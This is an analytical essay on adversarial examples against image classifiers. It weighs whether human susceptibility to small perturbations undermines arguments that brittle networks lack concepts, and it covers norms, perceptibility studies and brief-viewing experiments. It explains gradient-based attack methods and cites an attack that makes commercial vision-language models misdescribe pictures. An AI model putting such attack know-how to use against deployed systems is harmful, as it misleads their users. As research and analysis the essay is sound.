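# Perturbation size and perceptibility in comparisons of human and neural network brittleness

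## The argument from brittleness and the reply about perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gives the wrong answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition neural network, labelled "panda". They moved its colour values up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence according to the philosopher Buckner (2020) in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

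Researchers call this brittleness, and many of them take it as evidence that a network with a "panda" label lacks the concept of a panda, or at least the one people have. An obvious objection is that people misclassify altered pictures too. The reply, which we can call the size disanalogy, is that human mistakes are not comparable, because the alterations that fool people seem to be far bigger than the ones that fool networks, or else work only when the picture is shown briefly. This reply is intuitive and may be right, but it combines several claims, and some are shakier than others.

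### Classifiers and how to fool them

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers called pixel values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier is a program that turns such a list into a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score, usually with a probability called the "confidence". In a neural network, many layers of simple arithmetic produce the scores, using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train the network by feeding it labelled pictures and gradually adjusting the parameters so that the right labels score higher. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

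Training adjusts a network's parameters using the gradient, a list of how much the network's error would rise or fall if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Computers can calculate this efficiently for all the parameters at once. They can do the same for the numbers in the picture, which makes networks so easy to fool. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes whether raising each of the 150,528 pixel values helps or hurts the correct label, and moves every value in the direction that hurts, repeating the process if necessary.

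The result is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input that is found by searching for a way to make the system answer wrongly. The target can be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "gibbon". This search is white-box, meaning that it uses the system's internal parameters, and it has a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change. A norm measures that size as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

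Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Their method could only approximate the smallest perturbation, but it produced the wrong label for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. They had expected networks to be robust to such small changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image".

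The size of a perturbation was a poor predictor of how many errors it caused. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but 0% under adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as strong. The perturbations also transferred, meaning that those found by searching against one system affected another. After Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them somewhat, perturbations made for one digit network caused 43% errors in a second network trained on entirely different digits, while random noise of the same size caused under 3%. Transfer matters here because nobody can run a white-box search on a person, so anyone looking for perturbations that fool people has to find them on some other system and hope that they also work on people.

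### Why tiny changes can suffice

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are brittle because they are too close to linear, and small changes to each of a linear score's many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Early explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a positive total means "gibbon". Now shift every pixel value by 1/255, one step in the image file. If each shift has the same sign as its weight, each pixel value pushes the total up by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. That is next to nothing, but there are 150,528 of them:

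150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A change of 5.9 is large compared with a typical score. With weights of random sign and pixel values around 0.5, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a typical picture scores only about 2 above or below zero. Changing each pixel value by a third of a step would be enough to bring that score to zero. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, a change of 5.9 can raise the probability of "gibbon" from about 5% to about 95%.

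If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Each pixel value still changes by the same amount, so the perturbation is the same size by either norm, but its effect is nearly 400 times weaker. In general, with n pixel values and an average weight magnitude of m, the worst case grows as εmn, while the random case grows only with the square root of n. This is largely why ordinary camera noise doesn't change the labels a network assigns.

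Real networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and over short distances a linear approximation is accurate enough for an attack to work. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that computes the gradient of the error with respect to the picture, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by ε. With ε set to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, though people still read the digits without difficulty. The evidence for brittleness has therefore included both unnoticeable and plainly visible changes from early on.

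Even untrained networks can have this vulnerability. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a type long standard for images, with random parameters. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a single gradient step flips the output with probability at least 95%. The ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the original and d is the number of pixel values. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, and is of the same order as the third of a step in the example above.

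The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the system classifies differently. An untrained network has a tiny margin even though it has learned nothing. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it makes a tiny margin hard to treat as a distinctive sign of a badly learned concept. A tiny margin looks more like the default, which training would have to remove.

Adversarial training removes part of this brittleness. While the network is still learning, engineers search for perturbations that fool it and train it on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% this way, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. A robustified network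 is one trained this way, and a standard network is one trained only on ordinary images.

The gains on harder pictures are partial. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robustified networks for ImageNet. The best labels 79.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 62.3% after an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The weakest drops from 71.0% to 42.2%, so any claim about how brittle networks are should specify which networks it covers.

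### The exchange in three moves

The argument that brittle classifiers lack concepts is nearly as old as the discovery of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work only on naturally occurring pictures. Brendel, Mohanty, Bethge and colleagues (2018) saw "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines" in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a competition proposal. Borji (2022) concluded in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that people and networks classify images "in fundamentally different ways".

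A difference in processing does not settle whether a network has the concept of a panda, since two systems might recognise pandas by very different cues and both have the concept. Goodfellow and colleagues were also more careful than the Potemkin line suggests. They called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because deep networks, unlike shallow linear ones, can at least represent a function that resists perturbation. This does not mean that training will find that function.

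The second move is a reductio. If an error on a slightly altered picture showed that a classifier lacks the concept, then people who make such errors would lack it too. People plainly have the concept of a cat, so the inference proves too much. The usual evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018), which found that perturbations computed against networks also raised the error rate of people who saw the pictures only briefly. The paper also objects to defining adversarial examples as imperceptible, since nobody could then make one for a person without changing what that person perceives, and so breaking the definition.

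The reductio requires only that people make some errors of the kind that was supposed to be damning for networks, not that people be as easy to fool as networks are.

The size disanalogy denies this. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) state it most clearly, in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* They got ResNet-50, a widely used standard network, to label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile by changing each pixel value by no more than 1% of its range. They point out that a large enough perturbation would change anyone's answer, because it could replace the bananas with a crocodile, so the result is only meaningful if the perturbation is small. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation within the 1% limit makes a person see a crocodile.

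They admit that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown. But they are unimpressed by the brief-viewing experiment because it used medium-sized perturbations and similar categories, such as dog and cat, and people got about a quarter of the unaltered pictures wrong. They write that adversarial examples are "a profound problem for DNNs [deep neural networks], but not for humans". Borji similarly argues that human errors are less surprising when the perturbation can be visible, since one could keep enlarging it until people make the desired mistake.

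### The size disanalogy as numbered premises

Spelled out so that each part can stand or fall separately, the reply runs as follows.

1. Unhurried people keep their label for a picture under all small perturbations.
2. Networks do not keep theirs.
3. The size that fools people and the size that fools networks lie on a fair common scale, and comparable searches found them.
4. A gap this large shows that people and networks have different concepts.

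If any one of these fails, so does the disanalogy. The reductio would then again count against the argument from brittleness, which would need better support, but this would not show that networks have human concepts.

Premise 1 covers every small perturbation, including those nobody has tried. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, confirmed that people keep their labels under small perturbations computed from standard networks. They say the "prevailing assumption" is that this holds for any small perturbation, but they report counterexamples found by searching against robustified networks. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also report that images which fool state-of-the-art networks fool people, even when they are not rushed. Veerabadran, Goldman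 and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, allow that brittleness "may point to a fundamental difference between human and machine perception", but they found that changes of only two steps per pixel value slightly biased people's choices, with no time limit.

How much these results weaken the argument depends on what counts as a small perturbation. The crocodile conjecture is narrower than premise 1, because it concerns moving an arbitrary picture into an arbitrary category within a stated perturbation budget. None of these results refutes it, so someone could give up premise 1 and keep the conjecture.

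Premise 2 is secure for standard networks. For robustified ones it is true to a lesser extent, as the accuracy figures above show.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, doubt that people could see a gibbon in the panda picture even if they had to choose. They suggest that this may be due to "low-level physiological limitations on human visual acuity" and have little to do with how people classify objects. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, adds that some perturbations are too small to flip a single bit on an ordinary display, so they never reach the viewer. Engineers can also use a network's gradient to search for perturbations that fool it, but no such gradient is available for a brain.

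Premise 4 links a measurement to a claim about concepts, and no measurement of perturbation size can establish that link. Firestone, who collects remarks like the one about an "astonishing difference", objects that a system can know more than its behaviour reveals. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, ask whether some discrepancies between people and machines come from "the means of comparison themselves".

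Buckner raises a different worry, citing experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified natural pictures well. The perturbations therefore seem to carry real, predictive patterns that people cannot perceive. A network that relies on those patterns is not mistaking noise for pandas, though it is still an open question whether it has the human concept of a panda.

There is also reason to doubt that perturbation size closely tracks concepts. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 synthetic images designed to make pairs of robustified networks disagree, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robustified networks matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. These images were designed to be hard cases, so the results are weak evidence about everyday photographs. Still,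 all of these networks had been trained to resist small perturbations, and their categories did not closely match people's. If shrinking the gap in perturbation size does not align the categories, it is risky to infer a difference in concepts directly from that gap.

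## How perturbations are measured and what "imperceptible" means

The claim that people and networks differ in how large a perturbation it takes to fool them requires a measure of size that is fair to both. Most papers use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm, which are easy to compute but don't account for how people see.

### Two norms that can disagree

Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one grey level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is 1/255. If a perturbation changes a picture's n pixel values by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, its two sizes are:

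‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

When all n values change by the same amount c, up or down, the ℓ2 size is c√n. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. Changing every value by 8 grey levels therefore gives an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × 388, or about 12.2.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels in every value | 0.008 | 3.0 |
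| 8 grey levels in every value | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| 32 grey levels in every value | 0.125 | 48.7 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 |
| A 7 × 7 square from black to white | 1 | 12.1 |
| One typical photograph to another | up to 1 | about 130 |
| The whole picture from black to white | 1 | 388 |

The figure of 130 is for ImageNet photographs and comes from the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which discusses Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. It equals a change of about 85 levels to every value. Changing every value by 8 levels covers about 9% of that distance, but almost certainly in a different direction, so it doesn't move a picture 9% of the way to another photograph.

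This conversion is exact only when every value changes by the same amount. Otherwise, an ℓ∞ budget only sets a maximum ℓ2 size. For example, the 1% limit in Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture allows an ℓ2 size of at most 3.9. An ℓ2 budget limits the ℓ∞ size only very loosely. With an ℓ2 budget of 12.2, an attacker can shift the whole picture by 8 levels, or paint a small white square on a black background and change nothing else.

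The norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. The single pixel that goes from black to white is about 32 times larger than the 8-level change by ℓ∞, but the 8-level change is about 7 times larger by ℓ2. So the claim that people need larger perturbations is ambiguous without a stated norm.

ℓ2 sizes also depend on resolution. In a 32 by 32 picture, a size common in machine-learning research, an 8-level change to every value has an ℓ2 size of only 1.74, about the same as one white pixel. Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, which removes this dependence. Comparing raw ℓ2 budgets across pictures of different sizes is a mistake.

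### Why size is a poor guide to visibility

Adding 8 levels to every value in a photograph makes it slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original beside it. Adding 8 levels to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest makes the picture look grainy, even though the perturbation is the same size under both norms.

Vision scientists describe this kind of difference with a contrast threshold, the smallest difference between light and dark that an observer detects at some fixed rate, often 75% correct. The threshold depends heavily on the pattern. People see stripes best when a few light-dark pairs fit into one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. In good conditions, they can detect such stripes at a contrast below 1%. Finer stripes need more contrast, and beyond about 50 or 60 pairs per degree people can't see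 them at any contrast.

On a typical screen, one grey level near the middle of the range changes the light by a little under 2%, which is why a smooth sky sometimes shows faint bands. A one-level change can therefore be visible if it is broad and its surroundings are plain, but it may be invisible if it alternates from pixel to pixel across a textured area such as a lawn. When a viewer moves twice as far from the screen, every pattern looks twice as fine, although neither norm has changed.

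How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image it is added to. *VIP* (2025), which presents a way of hiding parts of photographs from AI models that read images, reports that perturbations stand out most in flat, uniform regions. Its search produced better-looking pictures with no limit on perturbation size than with a fixed ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, presumably because a single limit is too loose for a blank wall and needlessly tight for foliage. The brief-viewing experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* suggests that a small change in pixel values can also look larger in dark areas.

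### Perceptual measures

Engineers have tried to build measures that track what people see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to classify images and takes the differences between the network's internal responses at several layers. It then combines those differences using weights fitted to people's judgments of which distorted patch looks closer to an original. An LPIPS score of 0 means no measured difference.

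*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS and SSIM at three ℓ∞ budgets. Average LPIPS rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. At 8/255 the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so images made with the same budget can differ widely in measured distortion.

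RAID also avoids calling any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS score shows that measured distortion is low, not whether people can see it. This is right for two reasons. LPIPS has no built-in threshold at which a change becomes visible, and its weights come from judgments about particular kinds of distortion, while an adversarial search can try other kinds. LPIPS is also an awkward measure for this debate because it estimates what people see from a standard network's internal responses, and how closely those responses match human vision is part of the dispute.

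A measure can agree well with human ratings of ordinary distortions and still fail on distortions that a search finds. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, fitted two network-based measures to a large set of human ratings of distorted pictures. On ratings held back for testing, the measures' correlations with people's scores were 0.86 and 0.84. But when they used each measure to construct the changes it rated most and least noticeable, those ratings often didn't match what people saw.

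### Four things people call perceptibility

"Imperceptible" can mean quite different things in different papers, so it helps to use separate terms. Detection is noticing that someone has altered a picture without having the original for comparison. Discrimination is telling the altered picture from the original when both are available. Recognition is seeing what the perturbation looks like, such as a snout or a patch of fur. Influence is a change in a person's answers, which can happen even if the person notices nothing.

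These can easily occur separately. People could discriminate the slightly brighter photograph from the original side by side, but wouldn't detect the change if they saw the photograph alone. In Elsayed and colleagues' account of the panda perturbation, people can detect the pattern once it is magnified enough to be visible, but they don't recognize any meaningful structure in it. Other perturbations have recognizable content. Elsayed and colleagues describe a cat picture that was altered so that a network would classify it as a computer from many viewpoints, and the altered picture had features that look computer-like to people too. A perturbation could in principle influence people without their detecting it, and the experiments on viewing time are relevant to how often this happens.

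How much visibility matters also depends on the purpose. An attacker who wants to get a picture past a human moderator needs the perturbation to go unnoticed. Someone asking about concepts should care much less about visibility, because grain on a photograph of a sparrow doesn't make it a different bird. In the brief-viewing experiment, the main budget of 32 grey levels was large enough for people to notice, but the researchers judged that it didn't change the correct label for anyone with time to look. A network that changes its label under visible grain is still making a mistake that people don't make. The argument from brittleness therefore doesn't depend on the perturbations being invisible, although invisibility makes the examples more striking.

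### What people notice at standard budgets

Researchers often set the limit of "imperceptible" by convention or by eye. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes how six US election security experts looked at physical examples of perturbed images and chose a level for each norm by majority vote. They chose 16/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 20 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes). Other researchers' tests on larger groups suggest that 16/255 is on the high side.

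The largest of these studies is by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The pictures showed ten birds, each in its original version and with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. For every picture, people said whether it was perturbed. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations, caught a majority at 4/255, and caught over 80% at 8/255.

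The task was probably easier than it would be in real life, because participants had seen examples of a strong and a weak perturbation beforehand and saw each bird several times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, which could have encouraged people to answer "perturbed" by default. But they can't have done this much, or they would have given that answer for the one-level perturbations too.

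Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower rates. Their perturbations make commercial AI models describe a picture as if it showed something else. People judged which pictures were perturbed in a random mix of 25 perturbed and 25 clean ones, and the researchers averaged the results over ten groups of users. At 16/255, people identified 42% of the perturbed pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

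It is tempting to read 42% as "worse than a coin toss, so basically invisible". That would be wrong, because these people hardly ever raised a false alarm. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of picture apart from how willing they are to say "perturbed". Its standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means pure guessing. Zhao and colleagues' figures give a d′ of about 1.9 at 16/255 and 0.9 at 8/255. Under the theory's usual assumptions, people with the same eyesight but no reluctance to say "perturbed" would have caught about 82% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255, and about 67% at 8/255. They would also have flagged many more clean ones. A detection rate without its false-alarm rate therefore says little about visibility.

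Tests of discrimination have been less careful. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate the person. They showed 26 volunteers an original and a perturbed photograph side by side, 30 pairs for each budget, and asked which was perturbed, with the option to answer that the two were the same. The volunteers were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

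The 35% score doesn't establish that nobody can see a perturbation of 4/255. Xu and colleagues draw that conclusion by treating 35% as chance, since there were three possible answers. But as they describe the study, every pair contained a perturbed photograph, so "the same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would score 0%, and one who guessed between left and right would score about 50%. A score of 35% could mean that people saw nothing and guessed part of the time, or that they saw the difference in a third of the pairs.

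| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Say whether a single picture is perturbed | over 50% | over 80% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Say whether a single picture is perturbed | – | 27.4% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pick the perturbed picture from a pair | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

At 8/255, the rate runs from about a quarter to more than four fifths. Some of this variation comes from the tasks and some from the pictures, but the type of perturbation also matters. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues gave ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20. People picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the last two.

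In fact all 40 pictures were perturbed. Since everyone had to pick half of them, the four rates average 50% however visible the perturbations were, so they rank the attacks but don't measure detection. Neither the ℓ∞ budget nor the ℓ2 size explains the ranking. All four attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, and the attack that people picked 84% of the time had a slightly smaller average ℓ2 size (0.057, apparently per pixel value) than the one they picked 54% of the time (0.060).

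Standard networks can still fail with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the size that people almost always missed. Redgrave and Czajka also trained a standard network to tell 200 kinds of birds apart. It labelled 73.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack with that budget. The studies do undermine the habit of calling budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 imperceptible without testing whether people can see the changes.

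### The part that is true by definition

Suppose a perturbation is imperceptible to someone if the altered picture looks exactly the same to them as the original. Someone who labels pictures by how they look will then give both pictures the same label, so no imperceptible perturbation can fool them. This is why Elsayed and colleagues object to defining adversarial examples as imperceptible.

A familiar contrast is that imperceptible changes to a picture fool networks but not people. The discovery that they fool networks was surprising. The result for people is guaranteed, because "imperceptible" is defined by human perception for both networks and people, and a change that people can't see won't alter how they label a picture by its appearance. The same would be true of any creature that labels pictures by how they look to it, even one with no concept of the objects in them, if it couldn't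 perceive the changes.

Elsayed and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the word "mistake". If a mistake is any answer that differs from what people say, people as a group can't make one. They therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume their perturbations are too small to change what the picture really shows.

Only part of the asymmetry is true by definition. The crocodile conjecture limits perturbations to 1% of the pixel range, and whether a change that small could make a person see a crocodile is an empirical question. This is a good reason to state the disanalogy in terms of size rather than imperceptibility.

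The definitional point also holds only if "imperceptible" means that people cannot tell the altered image from the original. If it means that nobody would notice that the image had been altered, an imperceptible perturbation could in principle fool people. If a photograph of a cat were altered so skilfully that everybody saw an ordinary dog, people who had never seen the original would misidentify the animal without suspecting any alteration. Whether a small perturbation can do this has to be tested experimentally.

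### What gets lost before the mind is involved

Some perturbations never reach the viewer because saving the image rounds them away. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so if an attack changes a value from 100 to 100.3, the file stores 100. Rounding would also erase the change of a third of a level that brought the simple linear classifier's score to zero. Elsayed and colleagues note that the panda perturbation is smaller than one level, so an 8-bit PNG can't store it as it is. The network, however, receives the unrounded numbers.

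Firestone uses cases like this to question whether people's failure to see a perturbation shows that they process information differently from networks. Screens drop some of the perturbation, and the eye then loses more. Human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees of gaze and gets steadily blurrier further out, whereas a network receives the whole image at full resolution. If a pattern is lost in the eye, people ignore it because of the eye's limits, not because of how they process what they see. Firestone suggests that people might also pick up some of these regularities if they could see them.

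Elsayed and colleagues put a layer that imitates the eye's blur in front of their networks, then searched for perturbations that worked despite the blur. The resulting changes could make a cat look somewhat dog-like to people. In an informal comparison using a cat picture, the perturbation looked less like a dog when they left the layer out. This suggests that the layer helped, but they compared only one picture, and using ten networks at once and allowing large perturbations may also have contributed.

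Rounding pixel values can only remove changes smaller than one grey level, and the bird network failed almost completely with a budget of one full level, which a file can store. The eye's limits matter more, but people can move their eyes, lean in and zoom. Magnifying the panda perturbation gets around much of the acuity problem, and people still recognize nothing in it. This isn't decisive, because Berardino and colleagues point out that how visible a distortion is by itself may not show how visible it is on top of a picture. Still, anyone who attributes the whole gap to screens and eyes has to explain why so many of these patterns look like noise at any magnification.

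### Measuring size in each system's own terms

If pixel norms ignore perception and human thresholds are specific to people, a fairer method might measure each perturbation against the sensitivity of the system that receives it. Berardino and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a related purpose, testing how well models of vision predict what people notice.

Take a model that turns a picture into a list of internal responses, with a little random noise in each. Add a perturbation of ℓ2 size α in direction u, meaning a particular pattern of ups and downs across the pixel values. If α is small, the responses move by about αJu, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each response. An observer who relies on these responses can tell the two pictures apart only when the movement stands out from the noise. This puts a lower limit on the threshold T in that direction:

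T(u) ≥ β / ‖Ju‖₂

Here β depends on the amount of noise. The model's most noticeable distortion is the direction u that maximizes ‖Ju‖₂, and its least noticeable distortion is the direction that minimizes it. J is too big to handle directly, but a computer can find both directions by starting from random noise and repeatedly applying the model's sensitivities to it.

The ℓ2 norm is itself a very crude model of this type. Its responses are just the pixel values, so under this model a perturbation of a given ℓ2 size is equally visible in every direction.

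Berardino and colleagues then measured people's thresholds. Observers saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. Because they had to choose, reluctance to report a change could not skew the results. After 120 trials for each distortion, the researchers estimated the observer's threshold, the strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time. If a model resembles human vision, the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable should have a much higher threshold than the one it predicts to be most noticeable.

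In an experiment with ten observers and six photographs, the early layers of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, matched human perception better than the deeper ones. People could easily see the distortions that the deeper layers responded to most, but the distortions that the layers responded to least also generally became easier to see with depth. The deeper layers therefore barely respond to some changes that are fairly obvious to people, which is the opposite of the usual adversarial example. In a second experiment with 19 observers, a model of early visual processing with 12 adjustable parameters matched human perception clearly better than a network with 436,908, though both had been trained on the same human ratings. The experiments were small, but the thresholds are based on many trials.

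*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) cautions that the method uses only the two extreme directions, so it can't distinguish models that agree on those and differ elsewhere.

A perturbation that changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" usually changes its internal responses a lot. If we measured perturbations by how much they change the internal responses of the network or person viewing the image, this one would usually count as large. Networks and people would then look more alike, because both change their answers when a perturbation is large by this measure.

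This is fairer in one way, but it nearly rules out brittleness by definition, so the definitional problem returns, now in the network's favour. If we measure a perturbation by how strongly a system reacts to it, any perturbation that changes the answer will tend to count as large, and even the worst classifier will look robust. Thresholds are also harder to define for networks. A person's responses vary from one look to the next, which gives their thresholds a natural unit. Because an ordinary trained network gives the same output every time, researchers have to choose how much noise to add, and the network's threshold depends on that choice. Berardino and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratios of thresholds within a model, but a comparison between people and networks can't avoid it.

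Human thresholds are easier to defend when the question is whether a network has the human concept of a panda. People apply that concept to what they can see. Leaving aside whether an unseen difference could ever change the correct label, if nobody can tell two pictures apart under any conditions, the concept applies to both or to neither. A network that labels one a panda and the other a gibbon therefore departs from the human concept in that case, however large the change is for the network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the same view of robustness, holding that a perturbation that changes a classifier's output should also change how a person classifies the picture.

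That defence doesn't apply to the question of whether people are less brittle than networks, because human thresholds are defined by the reactions of one of the two systems being compared. The size disanalogy involves both questions, since it first compares how easily people and networks go wrong and then draws a conclusion about concepts. For the comparison, a pixel norm is probably the least bad option, because its definition doesn't depend on how either system reacts. But then the result depends on which norm is used, and it is a result about pixel values, which may have little to do with what anyone can see.

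## Viewing time and human susceptibility

People also misclassify perturbed pictures, but those who distinguish human from neural network brittleness by perturbation size usually reply that this happens only when people are in a hurry. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams, mainly at Google. In the first, people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, while in the second they could mostly look for as long as they liked.

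### Errors after a glimpse

The experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* had 38 participants. They sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a small cross, and then a picture appeared for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten random black-and-white patterns followed, each lasting 20 ms. These patterns, called masks, keep the brain from continuing to process the picture after it disappears. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Depending on the session, the choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

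The perturbations came from a white-box search against ten networks at once, on the theory that a perturbation that fools ten networks is more likely to fool another system, including a human. The search could change each pixel by at most 32 grey levels. The perturbations transferred well to a version of ResNet-50 that the search hadn't used, which gave the opposite label to 87% of the altered cats and dogs, 85% of the spiders and snakes, and 57% of the vegetables.

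A perturbation this strong could cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers also added each perturbation flipped top to bottom. The flipped version has the same size under every norm and looks just as grainy, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It fooled the same network at most 1.3% of the time.

People also did worse with the upright perturbations, though by much less. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include the same experiment in their later paper, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The effect was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. If we count each participant once for every pair of categories they saw, only 61 of 91 made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones.

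The flipped control doesn't fully rule out masking. An upright perturbation follows the picture's outlines, so it might hide the muzzle that shows an animal is a dog, while the flipped one misses it. Another set of trials avoids this problem by having no right answer. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed by 40 grey levels towards either "cat" or "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. Hiding parts of the aeroplane wouldn't favour the target category, but people chose it more than half the time with all three pairs of categories, and most often with the spider and snake pair. This suggests that the perturbations biased people's choices towards the target category, though people could choose "dog" without believing that the aeroplane was one.

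This bias was clear in people's fastest answers and statistically undetectable in their slowest, although everyone had seen the pictures for about the same time. Reflection may correct a first impression, but it is at least as plausible, as the researchers suggest, that people answer quickly and confidently when a perturbation happens to work well on them.

The most direct evidence that perturbations fool people only when viewing time is short comes from one picture. It appears in the slides of a talk about the experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Four of six participants called a perturbed picture of a spider a snake after a brief look, but none of 13 people did when they could look at length. According to the slides, the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. That may be right, but the 13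 answered an email survey after the experiment, and the researchers had picked the picture as a striking example.

### What a glimpse leaves out

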